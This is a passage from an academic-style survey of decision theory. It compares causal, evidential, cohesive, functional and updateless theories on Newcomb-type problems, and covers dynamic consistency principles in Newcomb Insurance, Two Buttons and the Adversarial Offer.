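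In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) arrived at a similar rule while criticising a defence of standard decision theory. Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne had argued that if a theory leads people into disaster only when they can't bind themselves, the disaster doesn't count against the theory. In one of their examples, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on to Eve, and offers them to her one by one within two minutes. If she accepts infinitely many, she loses her place in Eden, a loss of 10. She gains by accepting each piece, whatever she does about the others, so she accepts them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself to stop after a hundred pieces, she would get nearly the whole apple and stay in Eden.

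Meacham replies that an Eve who can bind herself faces a different decision problem, and that doing well in one problem doesn't excuse doing badly in another. The excuse might work if every rule led her to disaster when she couldn't bind herself, but he shows that some don't. His *cohesive decision theory* evaluates a *comprehensive strategy* S, which assigns an act to every decision problem the agent could face:

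CoEU(S) = Σᵢ c₀(wᵢ : S) × u₀(wᵢ)

Here u₀ is her initial utility function and c₀(wᵢ : S) is her initial credence in world wᵢ on the supposition that she follows S. She performs the act that the best strategy specifies for her present problem. Unlike McClennen's theory, this doesn't require a resolution, because it makes no difference whether she ever planned anything.

The supposition can be evidential or causal, and the choice can change what the agent does. Suppose a predictor filled the boxes in Newcomb's problem before the agent was born. On the evidential version, a strategy of taking one box is evidence of a larger payoff from the start, so she takes one. On the causal version, she takes both because no commitment she could ever have made would affect the boxes, which is also why the rewritten follower of CDT ignores the 6:59 scan.

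*reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* describes the common idea as a single "generalized precommitment", made now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. This is an attractive way to explain the idea to someone who accepts ordinary precommitments, but it won't persuade a follower of CDT to apply the commitment to forecasts already made.

### Functional decision theory

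Functional decision theory (FDT) starts from the mathematical function that an agent computes when she decides. Yudkowsky and Soares introduce it with a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and her psychological twin, who is in a separate room and reasons exactly as she does. They get $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A follower of CDT reasons that defecting adds $1,000 whatever her twin does, so she defects. A follower of FDT reasons that she and her twin are computing the same function and will make the same choice, so she compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and cooperates.

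In Newcomb's problem, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor's model of her to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both compute 6288 + 1048 and one displays 7336, the other almost certainly does too, although neither affects the other. They call this relation *subjunctive dependence*: two physical systems that compute the same function both depend on it. An agent who follows FDT then reasons as follows:

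1. She identifies the function that her decision procedure computes.
2. For each possible output, she supposes that the function gives that output wherever anything computes it, including in a predictor's model of her.
3. She holds fixed everything that doesn't depend on the function.
4. She acts on the output with the best expected result.

EDT also recommends cooperating with the twin, but it differs from FDT when a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. The lesion doesn't compute anyone's decision, so a follower of FDT holds her risk of cancer fixed and smokes, while a simple evidentialist abstains. The follower of FDT can therefore take one box in Newcomb's problem and still smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares say that Gibbard and Harper thought no rational agent could consistently choose both.

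| Theory | What the agent evaluates | What she holds fixed | Observations she uses to weigh possibilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | An act | Whatever the act doesn't cause | All |
| EDT | An act | Only what she already knows | All |
| Cohesive theory | A strategy for every decision problem | Initial credences and utilities | None |
| UDT | A policy | Credences from before any observation | None |
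| FDT | An output of her decision function | Whatever doesn't depend on the function | None in the standard version |

### Why choosing a policy isn't enough

In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018) study an artificial agent that alternates between acting and observing. A hidden state of its environment may influence both its actions and its observations. They find two natural ways to extend EDT to this setting. Under the *action-evidential* version, the agent treats its next act as evidence about the hidden state. Under the *policy-evidential* version, it treats its whole future policy as evidence, including what it would do in situations that may never arise.

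Policy-evidential and action-evidential agents choose differently in a thought experiment about a parasite that makes its hosts ill and also fond of cats. An agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and may later come across a kitten. A policy-evidential agent notes that it wouldn't pet a kitten if it met one, takes this as a sign of good health, and skips the doctor. An action-evidential agent doesn't treat what it would do with a kitten it hasn't met as evidence about its health, so it goes to the doctor.

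CDT has only one extension because, as Everitt and colleagues prove, intervening on the whole policy gives the same forecast of the next observation as intervening on the next act alone. When the agent supposes that an intervention fixes its later acts, it gains no evidence from them about the hidden state, so in both calculations it weights the possible hidden states by its record so far.

| Problem | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
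|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box | One box | Both boxes |
| With a binding contract on offer before the forecast | Doesn't sign, one box | Doesn't sign, one box | Signs, one box |
| With a chance to look in the opaque box | Doesn't look, one box | Doesn't look, one box | Doesn't mind looking, both boxes |
| Kitten and doctor | Doctor, no petting | No doctor, no petting | Doctor, petting |

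The contract costs $300,000 and makes the agent pay $2,000 if it takes both boxes. In the row about looking, the policy-evidential agent avoids looking even though it evaluates whole policies, because it would take both boxes once it had seen inside. At each step it chooses a policy for the future based on everything it has seen, so it lacks *updatelessness*, the practice of not conditioning on observations when comparing policies.

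*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* makes this distinction precise. In an ordinary causal graph, arrows run from causes to effects. A *mechanised* graph gives each variable a companion that represents its mechanism, the rule by which it gets its value. The mechanism behind the agent's decision D is her decision rule R. A predictor forecasts her by way of her rule, so an arrow runs from R to the mechanism behind the prediction. If O is what she observes and U is her utility, the three theories maximise different quantities:

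- CDT: E[U | do(D = d), O = o]
- EDT: E[U | D = d, O = o]
- FDT: E[U | do(R = r)]

The "do" marks an intervention, which sets a variable without changing its causes. With transparent boxes, followers of CDT and EDT both condition on the contents, so supposing a different decision can't change their beliefs about the million. The FDT formula does not include the observation O. A different rule leads to a different prediction, so an FDT agent takes one box.

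The paper attributes this verdict to FDT's ignoring the observation, not to its unusual notion of causation. A theory that used ordinary physical causation, but intervened on the rule and ignored the observation, would also recommend one box. Logical causation does matter in the twin's case, if both players run the same source code. If adopting a different rule physically changes only what the agent's own copy of the code compiles into, her twin behaves as before. If it changes what that code compiles into anywhere, her twin's behavior changes too.

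This is compatible with the proof that policies make no difference under CDT, because the two papers intervene on different things. The proof's intervention sets the agent's acts without changing the hidden state that the predictor has already used. In the mechanised graph, the intervention sets the rule on which the prediction depends. A two-boxer will say that by the time she chooses, it is too late to set the rule that the prediction depended on.

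### Forgetting that one is in town

*Operationalizing FDT* tries to turn the theory into something a person could apply. The agent draws a graph of what depends on what, including facts about her own algorithm. In Parfit's hitchhiker, the answer to "Does my algorithm pay?" influences whether the driver rescues her, which influences whether she is in town. A rescue is worth 1,000 to her and paying costs 1. The informal statement of FDT leaves out how she should treat her observation that she is in town.

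| Supposition | Keeps "I am in town" | Forgets "I am in town" |
|---|---|---|
| My algorithm pays | 999 | 999 |
| My algorithm doesn't pay | 1,000 | 0 |

If the hitchhiker takes into account that she is already in town, her rescue is certain whatever she supposes about her algorithm, so she doesn't pay. To conclude that she should pay, as FDT's supporters want, she must set aside that knowledge while she decides.

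In ordinary causation, the effects of an act lie in the future, so an agent can't have observed them when she decides. But in a graph of logical dependence, she may already have observed something downstream of her decision. A theorist must therefore choose both whether to cut the links that lead into the decision, as CDT does, and whether the agent should disregard what she has observed downstream of it.

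| | Keep downstream observations | Forget downstream observations |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the links into the decision | Doesn't pay the driver | Pays the driver, refuses the blackmail |
| Leave the links in place | Doesn't pay the driver (this is EDT) | Pays the driver, pays the blackmail |

In this version of XOR blackmail, the agent finds a proof instead of a letter. The proof shows that she will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. The article leaves open which of the two forgetful options is better.

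Forgetting only the observations that depend on her decision doesn't help the agent in counterfactual mugging, because the coin's outcome doesn't depend on her decision. Under the article's final rule, she therefore never updates on observations. The reason comes from the Sleeping Beauty problem. Suppose Beauty wakes once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, without remembering any earlier waking. Each time, she can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. At a price of x dollars, a policy of buying loses x after heads and gains 2(1 − x) after tails, so it is worthwhile up to a price of about 67 cents. But suppose that on waking she raises her credence in tails to 2/3, as one standard view recommends, and also counts the gain from both tickets because her choice settles both. Like the driver, she then counts the second waking twice, once in her credence and once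 in her gain. She compares a loss of x/3 with a gain of 4(1 − x)/3 and will pay up to 80 cents, a price at which she loses 20 cents per experiment on average.

In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) avoids the double counting by assigning no probability to which waking this is. He presents his theory as the version of UDT and FDT for problems of this kind. Beauty uses only the probabilities of the coin and asks what her linked choices will bring about. How much she will pay then depends on what she cares about. She pays up to 67 cents if each waking self wants to maximize the total winnings of all her selves, and up to 50 cents if each cares about their average.

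An agent who ignores her observations still needs a way to handle facts she can prove. Suppose the mugger uses a distant digit of π instead of a coin, and asks for $100 if the digit is odd. Before doing the calculation, she would want to be someone who pays. *Operationalizing FDT* concedes that its rule won't make her pay here unless she separately commits to ignoring some of what she has proved. The rule also lets her change her credences after doing a sum in her head, but not after doing the same sum on a calculator, because the calculator's result counts as an observation. The article calls this boundary "arbitrary and ugly".

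### Peppermints and first credences

An agent who evaluates policies from an earlier viewpoint needs to know which viewpoint to use. Suppose a woman dislikes eating a peppermint about as much as losing $1. As a child, she gave some credence r to a story about a confectioner who pays $1,000 to anyone he predicts would eat a peppermint on learning that the story was false. She now knows it is false, and a friend offers her a peppermint. From her childhood viewpoint, the policy of eating it had an expected value of 1,000r − (1 − r) dollars, which is positive if r is above 1/1,001. Under cohesive decision theory, she should eat the peppermint if she gave the story a 1% chance, but refuse if she gave it a 1 in 2,000 chance.

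Two women with the same present beliefs and tastes can therefore have to act differently when offered the same peppermint, because one was a more credulous child. Machina's agents had a similar problem with risks they had run in the past. If the more credulous woman had also given equal credence to a rival confectioner who rewards people for refusing, the two stories would cancel out and she could choose by taste. So the advice can depend on how she once compared two fanciful stories, which she may not remember doing.

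Meacham recognises that using an agent's actual first credences is arbitrary, and prefers "ur-priors", the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence. Her choices then don't depend on the credences she happened to have as a child, but philosophers disagree about whether there is one correct set of ur-priors. He credits Dennis Whitcomb with another suggestion, which is to use the initial credences of an ideal subject in her situation. He also gives a formula that she could apply without knowing her initial credences. It averages over the initial credences she now thinks she might have had, and uses her present utilities in place of her initial ones.

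The same difficulty arises in Newcomb's problem. Meacham notes that even an evidentialist who could bind herself from the start would take both boxes if her initial credences already included their contents. Choosing in advance helps her only if she does so before she knows the relevant facts.

One objection to cohesive decision theory is that it is unreasonable to act on credences one has given up. Meacham replies that this begs the question if "reasonable" simply means maximising expected utility by one's current credences. He thinks we should accept a version of cohesive theory to the extent that its advice is intuitively correct. By that standard, any case in which its advice seems plainly wrong counts against the theory.

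### Accepting a loss in plain sight

Schwarz finds such a case in the transparent boxes, where he thinks it is rational to take both even though most people who do so leave with only $1,000. He rejects measuring the rationality of a pattern of behaviour by how much it benefits the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares reply to objections of this kind that the predictor punishes people who take two boxes, not rational agents, and that anyone can get the larger prize by predictably taking one. This is a good answer to the charge that the problem is unfair, but it doesn't show why someone who can see an empty box should leave $1,000 behind.

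Schwarz also argues that FDT fails by its own standard. In his example, a man deciding whether to have children is sure they would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable life to none. So FDT recommends that he have children. A follower of CDT in his place remains childless and has a better life. A defender of FDT can answer that this comparison covers only people who exist and leaves out the sons who were never born because their fathers followed CDT. Schwarz's supporters can reply that the man already knows he exists, so he doesn't need to consider whether he was born.

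In William MacAskill's *Bomb* example, the known loss is the agent's life. She must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it. The right box is empty and costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb in the left box because it expected her to take the right one, and it wrote her a note saying so. It would have left out the bomb if it had expected her to take the left box. The predictor made only one mistake in every 10²⁴ predictions. The agent is alone in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her choices again.

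| Policy | Usual result | If the predictor makes a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Take left even on seeing a bomb | No bomb, no cost | She burns to death |
| Take right on seeing a bomb | Bomb in the left box, she pays $100 | No bomb, no cost |

In advance, the left-box policy carries a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of death, and the right-box policy costs her almost exactly $100. The left-box policy is better unless she values her life at more than about $10²⁶. So under FDT, she should take the left box with the bomb in it, which MacAskill considers absurd.

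Defenders of FDT point out that an agent with the left-box policy will almost never see a bomb, so the example evaluates the policy only in the one case in a trillion trillion where it fails. MacAskill's supporters can accept this and still insist that the agent is now in that case. Defenders also argue that she may be the predictor's conscious simulation, in which case reaching for the left box keeps the bomb out of it. But this wouldn't help if the predictor had used some other method, and a follower of CDT could make the same argument.

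A more promising reply is that if she cares about every possible world in proportion to her initial credence in it, the $100 she saves in nearly all of them outweighs her death in this one. In an online exchange under *stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, one participant remarks that ignoring empirical observations fits very well with modal realism, the view that all possible worlds are equally real. But most people care far more about what happens to them in the world they can see, so they can admire the left-box policy and still have no reason of their own to carry it out.

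### Supposing that a sum has a different answer

The same participant finds it unclear what metaphysics would make sense of similar reasoning about logic, which FDT depends on. To compare her options, an agent must suppose that her decision function gives an output it doesn't actually give. If the function is deterministic, this is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. *Contaminated Worlds Theory* objects that FDT doesn't specify what else would then change. If we take the supposition literally, we can subtract 1048 from both sides and conclude that 6288 is not equal to itself. We could instead suppose that addition has an exception for this one pair of numbers. The two suppositions have very different consequences for everything else that relies on arithmetic.

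What should change is fairly clear in the twin's case, but less clear when a predictor has only a rough psychological profile of the agent. MacAskill argues that FDT's advice must change abruptly somewhere between a predictor that models the agent's reasoning and an equally accurate one that relies on a mere statistical sign, such as her nationality. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that an imperfect model weakens the dependence without eliminating it. The change in advice might then be gradual, but the agent would still need a way to measure how much of her function the predictor's model contains.

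*Operationalizing FDT* proposes that the agent start with an intuitive guess at the causal graph and then test it. The graph implies that certain variables are independent of each other once she knows the values of certain others. She checks whether her credences about logical facts follow this pattern, and revises the graph if they don't. If she already knows the facts, her credences are all close to 0 or 1 and reveal no pattern. She then has to go back to a state in which she didn't know them, or compare proofs, counting two facts as related if their shortest proofs share structure.

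Several graphs can fit the same pattern but imply different effects of an intervention. The article suggests that real graphs are rich enough to rule out most of the wrong ones, but acknowledges that a proper formalisation would not need the intuitive guess. Until someone supplies one, FDT gives definite advice only where people already agree about what depends on what.

The article also holds that a decision theory should give the right answer for the right reason. A reader commenting on the article asks why it then chooses between theories largely by whether their answers seem right. Supporters of UDT face the same question if their main reason for ignoring the coin is that people who ignore it win $10,000 half the time.

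## Which version of dynamic consistency should a predicted agent satisfy?

A follower of UDT always does what she would have planned, even if that means paying a mugger for nothing or taking a box with a bomb in it. A follower of CDT refuses to do such things, so she needs to say how closely her acts have to match her plans. "Match" can mean several things, and even in a problem with just two choices and one predictor, an agent's acts can match her plans in one sense but not in another.

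### Newcomb Insurance

Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), a defence of EDT, describes a problem called *Newcomb Insurance*. The agent first faces a small version of Newcomb's problem. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected her to take only that box and is empty otherwise. Before anyone opens it, she must bet on whether the predictor foresaw her choice. A bet that the forecast was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. She is almost certain that the forecast is right.

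| Plan | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

A sophisticated chooser starts with the bet. If p is her credence that the forecast was right, betting "right" is worth 25p − 75(1 − p) = 100p − 75, and betting "wrong" is worth 75 − 100p. She therefore bets "right" if p is above 0.75, whichever boxes she has taken.

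She then works back to the choice of boxes, knowing how she will bet. Let q be her credence that the predictor expected one box. Taking one box is worth 125q − 75(1 − q) = 200q − 75 dollars, and taking both is worth $25, so one box is better if q is above 1/2. As she settles on one box, she becomes confident that the predictor expected this, which makes one box look better. Settling on both boxes likewise makes taking both look better. CDT therefore seems to allow either choice, as long as she then bets "right".

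But another plan dominates each of these. In each column, "both boxes, bet 'wrong'" pays $50 more than "one box, bet 'right'", and "one box, bet 'wrong'" pays $50 more than "both boxes, bet 'right'". She can work this out before she starts.

Ahmed (2018), in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, blames the way CDT treats evidence. A follower of CDT ignores what her choice of boxes indicates about the forecast while she is making it, but relies on that evidence when she later bets. A follower of EDT uses the evidence both times. She expects about $125 from taking one box and betting "right", more than from any other plan, and she makes the same choices when she decides one step at a time.

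### From single choices to sequences

Ahmed criticizes the simplest argument for two-boxing, which is that a one-boxer knows she would be $1,000 richer if she took both boxes. He thinks this argument relies on a *could-have-done-better principle*: an agent should not choose an act if she knows that it leaves her worse off than some identifiable alternative would. He argues that whatever supports this principle also supports a *sequential* version, which rules out any sequence of choices that the agent knows in advance will leave her worse off than some identifiable alternative would. Followers of CDT violate the sequential version in Newcomb Insurance, so Ahmed concludes that they have no good reason to rely on the original principle either.

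Schwarz (2021) replies in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* that under the original principle, an agent should make the most of her present situation, in which she controls only her present act. She should treat her later acts like those of another person. In the prisoner's dilemma, a prisoner who confesses may know that both players would be better off if both stayed silent, but she can't bring that about by herself, so it doesn't show that she chose badly. Weirich (2015) argues similarly in his review of *Evidence, Decision and Causality* that an agent directly controls the options in front of her but only indirectly controls a sequence, so we should judge the sequence by judging each choice in it.

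This is a good reason to reject the sequential principle as a general rule. Newcomb Insurance is still puzzling, though, because its agent wants the same total payoff throughout, unlike the two prisoners, who want different things. Nothing she learns between the two choices surprises her. Schwarz himself thinks, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, that people who care only about the same total can't end up in a tragedy of the commons.

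They can still fail to coordinate, however. Suppose the agent has taken one box and believes that it holds $100:

| | Bet "right" | Bet "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| One box | $125 | $75 |
| Both boxes | $25 | $175 |

Changing only the bet would cost her $50, and changing only the boxes would cost her $100. She would gain only by changing both, but she never controls both at once. She also cannot get the $175 by planning for it. If she had set out to take both boxes, the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty, and she would have lost $25 on the bet.

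When she comes to bet, she may think she should have taken both boxes, so that she could now bet "wrong" and collect $175. Schwarz calls this loose talk. If she had taken both boxes, she would still have bet "right" and ended up with $25. She prefers the $175 plan to her own both before and after choosing the boxes, so her preferences haven't reversed.

### Three versions of consistency

Call a plan *choosable* if the agent could rationally settle on it in a single decision among all her plans. Schwarz, in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, and in his earlier article, distinguishes several principles that people might have in mind when they speak of dynamic consistency. Three of them are:

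- **Plan to acts:** if a plan is choosable, the agent can rationally carry it out step by step.
- **Acts to plan:** if the agent can rationally take each step of a plan, the plan is choosable.
- **Continuation:** once the agent has begun a choosable plan, the rest of it is still choosable.

All three versions hold under the assumptions of the classical result that the best plan stays best. Ahmed's sequential principle is close to the acts-to-plan version. Schwarz says that continuation is the most popular version in the literature, but he doesn't see why. It concerns an agent partway through a plan, and if it was irrational for her to begin the plan, there seems to be no reason why her attitude to the rest of it should stay the same.

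To apply these principles to an agent who faces a predictor, we need to know which plans are choosable. A plan's causal expected value changes with what she expects to do, so having the highest value isn't enough. As long as she expects to take one box, "both boxes, bet 'wrong'" looks best, but once she has taken both boxes, she expects to lose that bet. Many causal decision theorists therefore require a choice to be *ratifiable*, meaning that it still has the highest causal expected value once the agent is certain she will make it.

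No plan in Newcomb Insurance is ratifiable. The payoffs below treat the forecast as certain to be right:

| Plan she is certain to follow | What she expects | What looks better to her |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | Both boxes, bet "wrong" ($175) |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | Both boxes, bet "wrong" ($175) |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | One box, bet "wrong" ($75) |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | −$25 | One box, bet "wrong" ($75) |

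But each step is ratifiable on its own. If she is certain that she will take one box and then bet "right", she expects $125, and switching to both boxes would leave her with $25. So the acts-to-plan principle fails, because she can rationally take each step of a plan that she could not rationally choose as a whole.

Plan to acts holds, but only because she has no choosable plan to carry out. Schwarz thinks someone who had to pick a whole plan could only remain undecided. The stable state is to be evenly torn between the two plans that bet "wrong" if the predictor can't foresee how her indecision will end, but she will be torn between the two that bet "right" if it can.

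### Any ratifiable act, or only the best one?

Sometimes more than one option is ratifiable. Weirich (1986), in *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, discusses a case from Brian Skyrms called the Nice Demon, in which the predictor is certain to be right:

| | Predictor expected A | Predictor expected B |
|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 1 | 0 |
| Choose B | 0 | 2 |

An agent who is certain of choosing A would do worse by switching to B, and vice versa. *Permissive CDT* allows either option. *Best-equilibrium CDT* allows only the ratifiable option that is worth most to an agent who is certain of choosing it, which here is B.

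Weirich thinks only B is rational. William Harper proposed choosing the ratifiable option whose expected utility is highest at the last moment of deliberation. Under that rule, an agent who was fairly sure she was about to choose A should choose A. Weirich objects that these expected utilities are out of date by the time she has decided, because they leave out the information her decision gives her.

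Weatherson says that Arntzenius and Johan Gustafsson would also pick the better option in a case like this, while Jack Spencer and Melissa Fusco would permit either. Schwarz, in *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)*, prefers the stricter view, which gives the agent better results in the Nice Demon but violates more of the consistency principles.

### Newcomb Insurance with a coin

Schwarz adds a third option to the first stage of Newcomb Insurance. The agent can toss a fair coin to decide whether to take one box or both. The predictor is certain to foresee which option she picks, including the toss, but can't foresee how the coin will land. This adds two plans, with the payoffs averaged over the toss:

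| Plan | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Toss, bet "right" | $75 | −$25 |
| Toss, bet "wrong" | $125 | $25 |

Someone who is certain to toss gives each forecast a probability of 1/2. "Toss, bet 'wrong'" is worth (125 + 25)/2 = $75, and no other plan is worth more, so it is ratifiable. It is also the only choosable plan, because the four original plans still undermine themselves and "toss, bet 'right'" is worth only $25.

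Now suppose she makes the two choices separately. After tossing the coin she would bet "wrong", since the forecast is no better than a guess. After choosing one box or both without a toss, she would bet "right". This gives her three ratifiable first steps:

| First step | Later bet | What she expects if certain of that step |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | "Right" | $125 |
| Take both boxes | "Right" | $25 |
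| Toss the coin | "Wrong" | $75 |

Permissive CDT lets her toss the coin and complete the plan. Best-equilibrium CDT requires her to take one box, because that step is worth most, which forbids her from starting the only plan she could have chosen. Best-equilibrium CDT therefore violates Plan to acts.

Continuation holds in this example, because if she did toss the coin, both theories would tell her to bet "wrong", as the plan says.

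### Two Buttons

Schwarz devised *Two Buttons* to show that best-equilibrium CDT can violate continuation as well. The agent first chooses whether to press one button, then whether to press another. The agent is certain that the predictor has foreseen both choices. Her payoffs are:

| Plan | Predictor expected only the first press | Predictor expected anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Press both | $12 | $10 |
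| Press only the first | $12 | $0 |
| Press only the second | $12 | $0 |
| Press neither | $15 | $0 |

If she is certain that she will press both buttons, she expects $10 from doing so and nothing from any other plan, so pressing both is ratifiable. Pressing only the first is not, because someone certain of doing that would expect $12 from it and $15 from pressing neither. The other two plans also fail, because someone certain of either would expect nothing from it and $10 from pressing both. Pressing both is therefore the only choosable plan.

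Suppose she has pressed the first button. Pressing neither is no longer possible, so no better option rules out stopping here. If she is certain she won't press the second button, she expects $12 whether or not she presses it, so stopping is ratifiable. Pressing it is also ratifiable, but if she is certain she will press it, she expects $2 less. Under best-equilibrium CDT, she should therefore stop, although the plan was to press both.

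Permissive CDT lets her press the second button, and Schwarz proves that it satisfies continuation whenever agents have stable preferences and learn nothing relevant between choices. Suppose a plan is ratifiable, meaning that an agent who is certain she will follow it ranks it at least as high as every other plan, including those that begin with the same steps. She learns nothing by taking those steps, since she was already certain she would take them. She therefore still ranks the rest of the plan at least as high as any other way of continuing.

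### A gap in the permissive theory

Proving that permissive CDT satisfies plan to acts is harder. Schwarz's proof needs further assumptions, including that the agent always knows what she would go on to do if she departed from the plan now. She may not know this if she would later face two equally good options.

Schwarz describes such a case, *Middle Knowledge*, in *A plan you shouldn't follow (even if you think you will)*. A left-hand door leads to a room with $7 in a transparent box. A right-hand door leads to a room with a black box and a white box, both opaque. The agent must take exactly one box from whichever room she enters. A psychologist has worked out which box she would take if she went right, and has put $10 in that box.

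Suppose the other opaque box is empty, and the agent thinks the $10 is equally likely to be in either box. The plans "go right and take black" and "go right and take white" are then worth $5 each, so going left for $7 is the best plan, even if she is certain to follow it. But when she considers only which door to choose, she reasons that if she went right, she would take whichever box the psychologist had expected. Going right is therefore worth $10, which makes it the better first step, although neither plan that starts that way is worth more than $5.

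| Principle | Permissive CDT | Best-equilibrium CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Plan to acts | Holds outside unusual cases like Middle Knowledge | Fails in the coin variant |
| Acts to plan | Fails in Newcomb Insurance | Fails in Newcomb Insurance |
| Continuation | Holds | Fails in Two Buttons |

The entry for permissive CDT under continuation assumes that the agent learns nothing relevant between her choices.

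### How more control can leave an agent worse off

In the coin variant, a follower of best-equilibrium CDT gets $125 if she makes the two choices separately. If she chose the whole plan at once, she would toss the coin, bet "wrong" and average $75. So before the forecast, she should be willing to pay up to $50 to keep the choices separate. This is odd, because someone who controls the whole plan could still take one box and bet "right".

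However, she can't rationally settle on that plan. If she controls both choices, she will notice that taking both boxes and betting "wrong" would pay $50 more, whatever the box holds. The predictor knows she won't settle on taking one box, so it doesn't reliably fill the box.

| How she chooses | If the box holds $100 | If the box is empty | How often it holds $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole plan: toss, bet "wrong" | $125 on average | $25 on average | Half the time |
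| In steps: one box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 | Always |

Whatever is in the box, the planner does at least as well as the agent who chooses in steps. But she ends up with less because her box is empty half the time. An agent unexpectedly offered control of both choices after the forecast would have no reason to refuse it. The control harms her only when the predictor can foresee that she will have it.

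Schwarz compares the planner with a two-boxer in Newcomb's problem, to whom the predictor offers a worse pair of boxes. He also proves that, outside unusual cases like Middle Knowledge, whenever best-equilibrium CDT violates plan to acts, having control over the whole sequence of acts is evidence that the predictor has offered worse options. If he is right, the violation shows only that choosing a plan and choosing each act separately can be different problems, even when the available acts are the same.

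An evidentialist is unlikely to accept this explanation, because it separates how well an agent chooses from how good her options are, as Joyce's reply to the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument does. She also doesn't need it here, since an agent who follows EDT takes one box, bets "right" and gets $125 whether or not she controls both choices.

### Paying to swap a box

Schwarz's explanation is harder to apply to a case in Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle* (2021). The agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C. She may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one, with A following C. A predictor that is certain to be right has predicted which box she will end up with, and has put nothing in that box, $100 in the next one, and a bill for $100 in the one after that.

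Suppose she has taken A, and let x be her credence that she will keep it. If the predictor expected her to keep A, then A is empty and B holds $100. If it expected her to swap, A holds the bill and B is empty. Keeping A is therefore worth −100(1 − x) = 100x − 100, and swapping is worth 100x − 60. Swapping is $40 better whatever x is, so CDT tells her to pay the $60, and the box she gets is empty. A follower of EDT keeps the box she first took and loses nothing.

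As a whole plan, though, "take A and swap" is worse than "take B and keep it", which leads to the same box without the fee. So an agent choosing among plans would consider only the three plans without a swap. In a comment on Schwarz's article, Gallow argued that continuation therefore fails even for causal theories that permit any stable choice.

Schwarz's answer distinguishes choosing a plan from merely ending up performing it. None of the three plans is ratifiable, since someone certain to keep A would rather keep B. The agent can only remain undecided until something other than a rational choice settles which box she takes. No plan was choosable, so continuation, as he states it, doesn't apply. When she sees which box she has taken, she also learns something she couldn't have foreseen. He concedes that this information making such a difference is odd, and that a principle about plans she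 may *perform* seems to fail.

Gallow does not conclude that CDT is wrong. He regards the agent's earlier and later selves as separate agents, who can predictably ruin one another even though each chooses rationally. Schwarz prefers to say that the predictor treats followers of CDT worse. A follower of EDT first picks up an empty box, whereas a follower of CDT first picks up a box containing a bill for $100. But each could have picked any of the three boxes, so it is less clear than in Newcomb's problem that one had worse options.

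### Valuing plans from the start

A causal decision theorist could instead try to remove the mismatch by changing how CDT values acts. Rothfus (2022), in *A plan-based causal decision theory*, starts from a sequential problem that Spencer had used to show that standard versions of CDT violate a principle Spencer defends. Rothfus attributes the violation to an awkward difference in how causal theorists usually value present and future acts. A version of CDT that values both the same way satisfies the principle in that problem, but Rothfus shows that it violates it in some others.

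EDT also has conflicts between plans and acts, as when its followers pay for a blindfold before looking into transparent boxes. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) argues that every theory satisfying two particular attractive postulates fails in a similar way, given the assumptions about agents' beliefs that underlie the charges of inconsistency against CDT and EDT. If so, anyone who rejects CDT for this reason but keeps those assumptions and both postulates will end up with another theory that has the same fault.

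## Offers that make an agent pay to lose

A two-boxer can say that the million was never hers to win. She expects the opaque box to be empty, so she won't pay more than $1,000 to play Newcomb's problem, and nobody can make money by selling her the game. Oesterheld and Conitzer wanted a harder case for her, in which a follower of CDT gives up money that she could keep by doing nothing. Such a case may also matter more in practice, because people would have a reason to seek out followers of CDT if they could profit from them, whereas one can dismiss a predictor who hands out millions as too unlikely to worry about.

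### The Adversarial Offer

In the *Adversarial Offer*, a seller offers two opaque boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may buy at most one. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy, so if she expected him to buy nothing, both boxes contain $3. The buyer and seller both think her prediction is right with probability 0.75. The buyer cannot randomize his choice, and he wants as much money as possible on average.

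| | Seller expected first box | Seller expected second box | Seller expected no purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the first box | −$1 | +$2 | +$2 |
| Buys the second box | +$2 | −$1 | +$2 |
| Buys nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Let p₁ be the buyer's credence, before he chooses, that the seller predicted he would buy the first box, and let p₂ be the same for the second. The first box is worth 3(1 − p₁) − 1 = 2 − 3p₁ dollars by the causal formula, and the second is worth 2 − 3p₂. The seller made only one prediction, so p₁ and p₂ add up to at most 1, and at least one of them is 1/2 or less. At least one box is therefore worth $0.50 or more to him. Buying nothing is worth $0, so under CDT he should buy a box.

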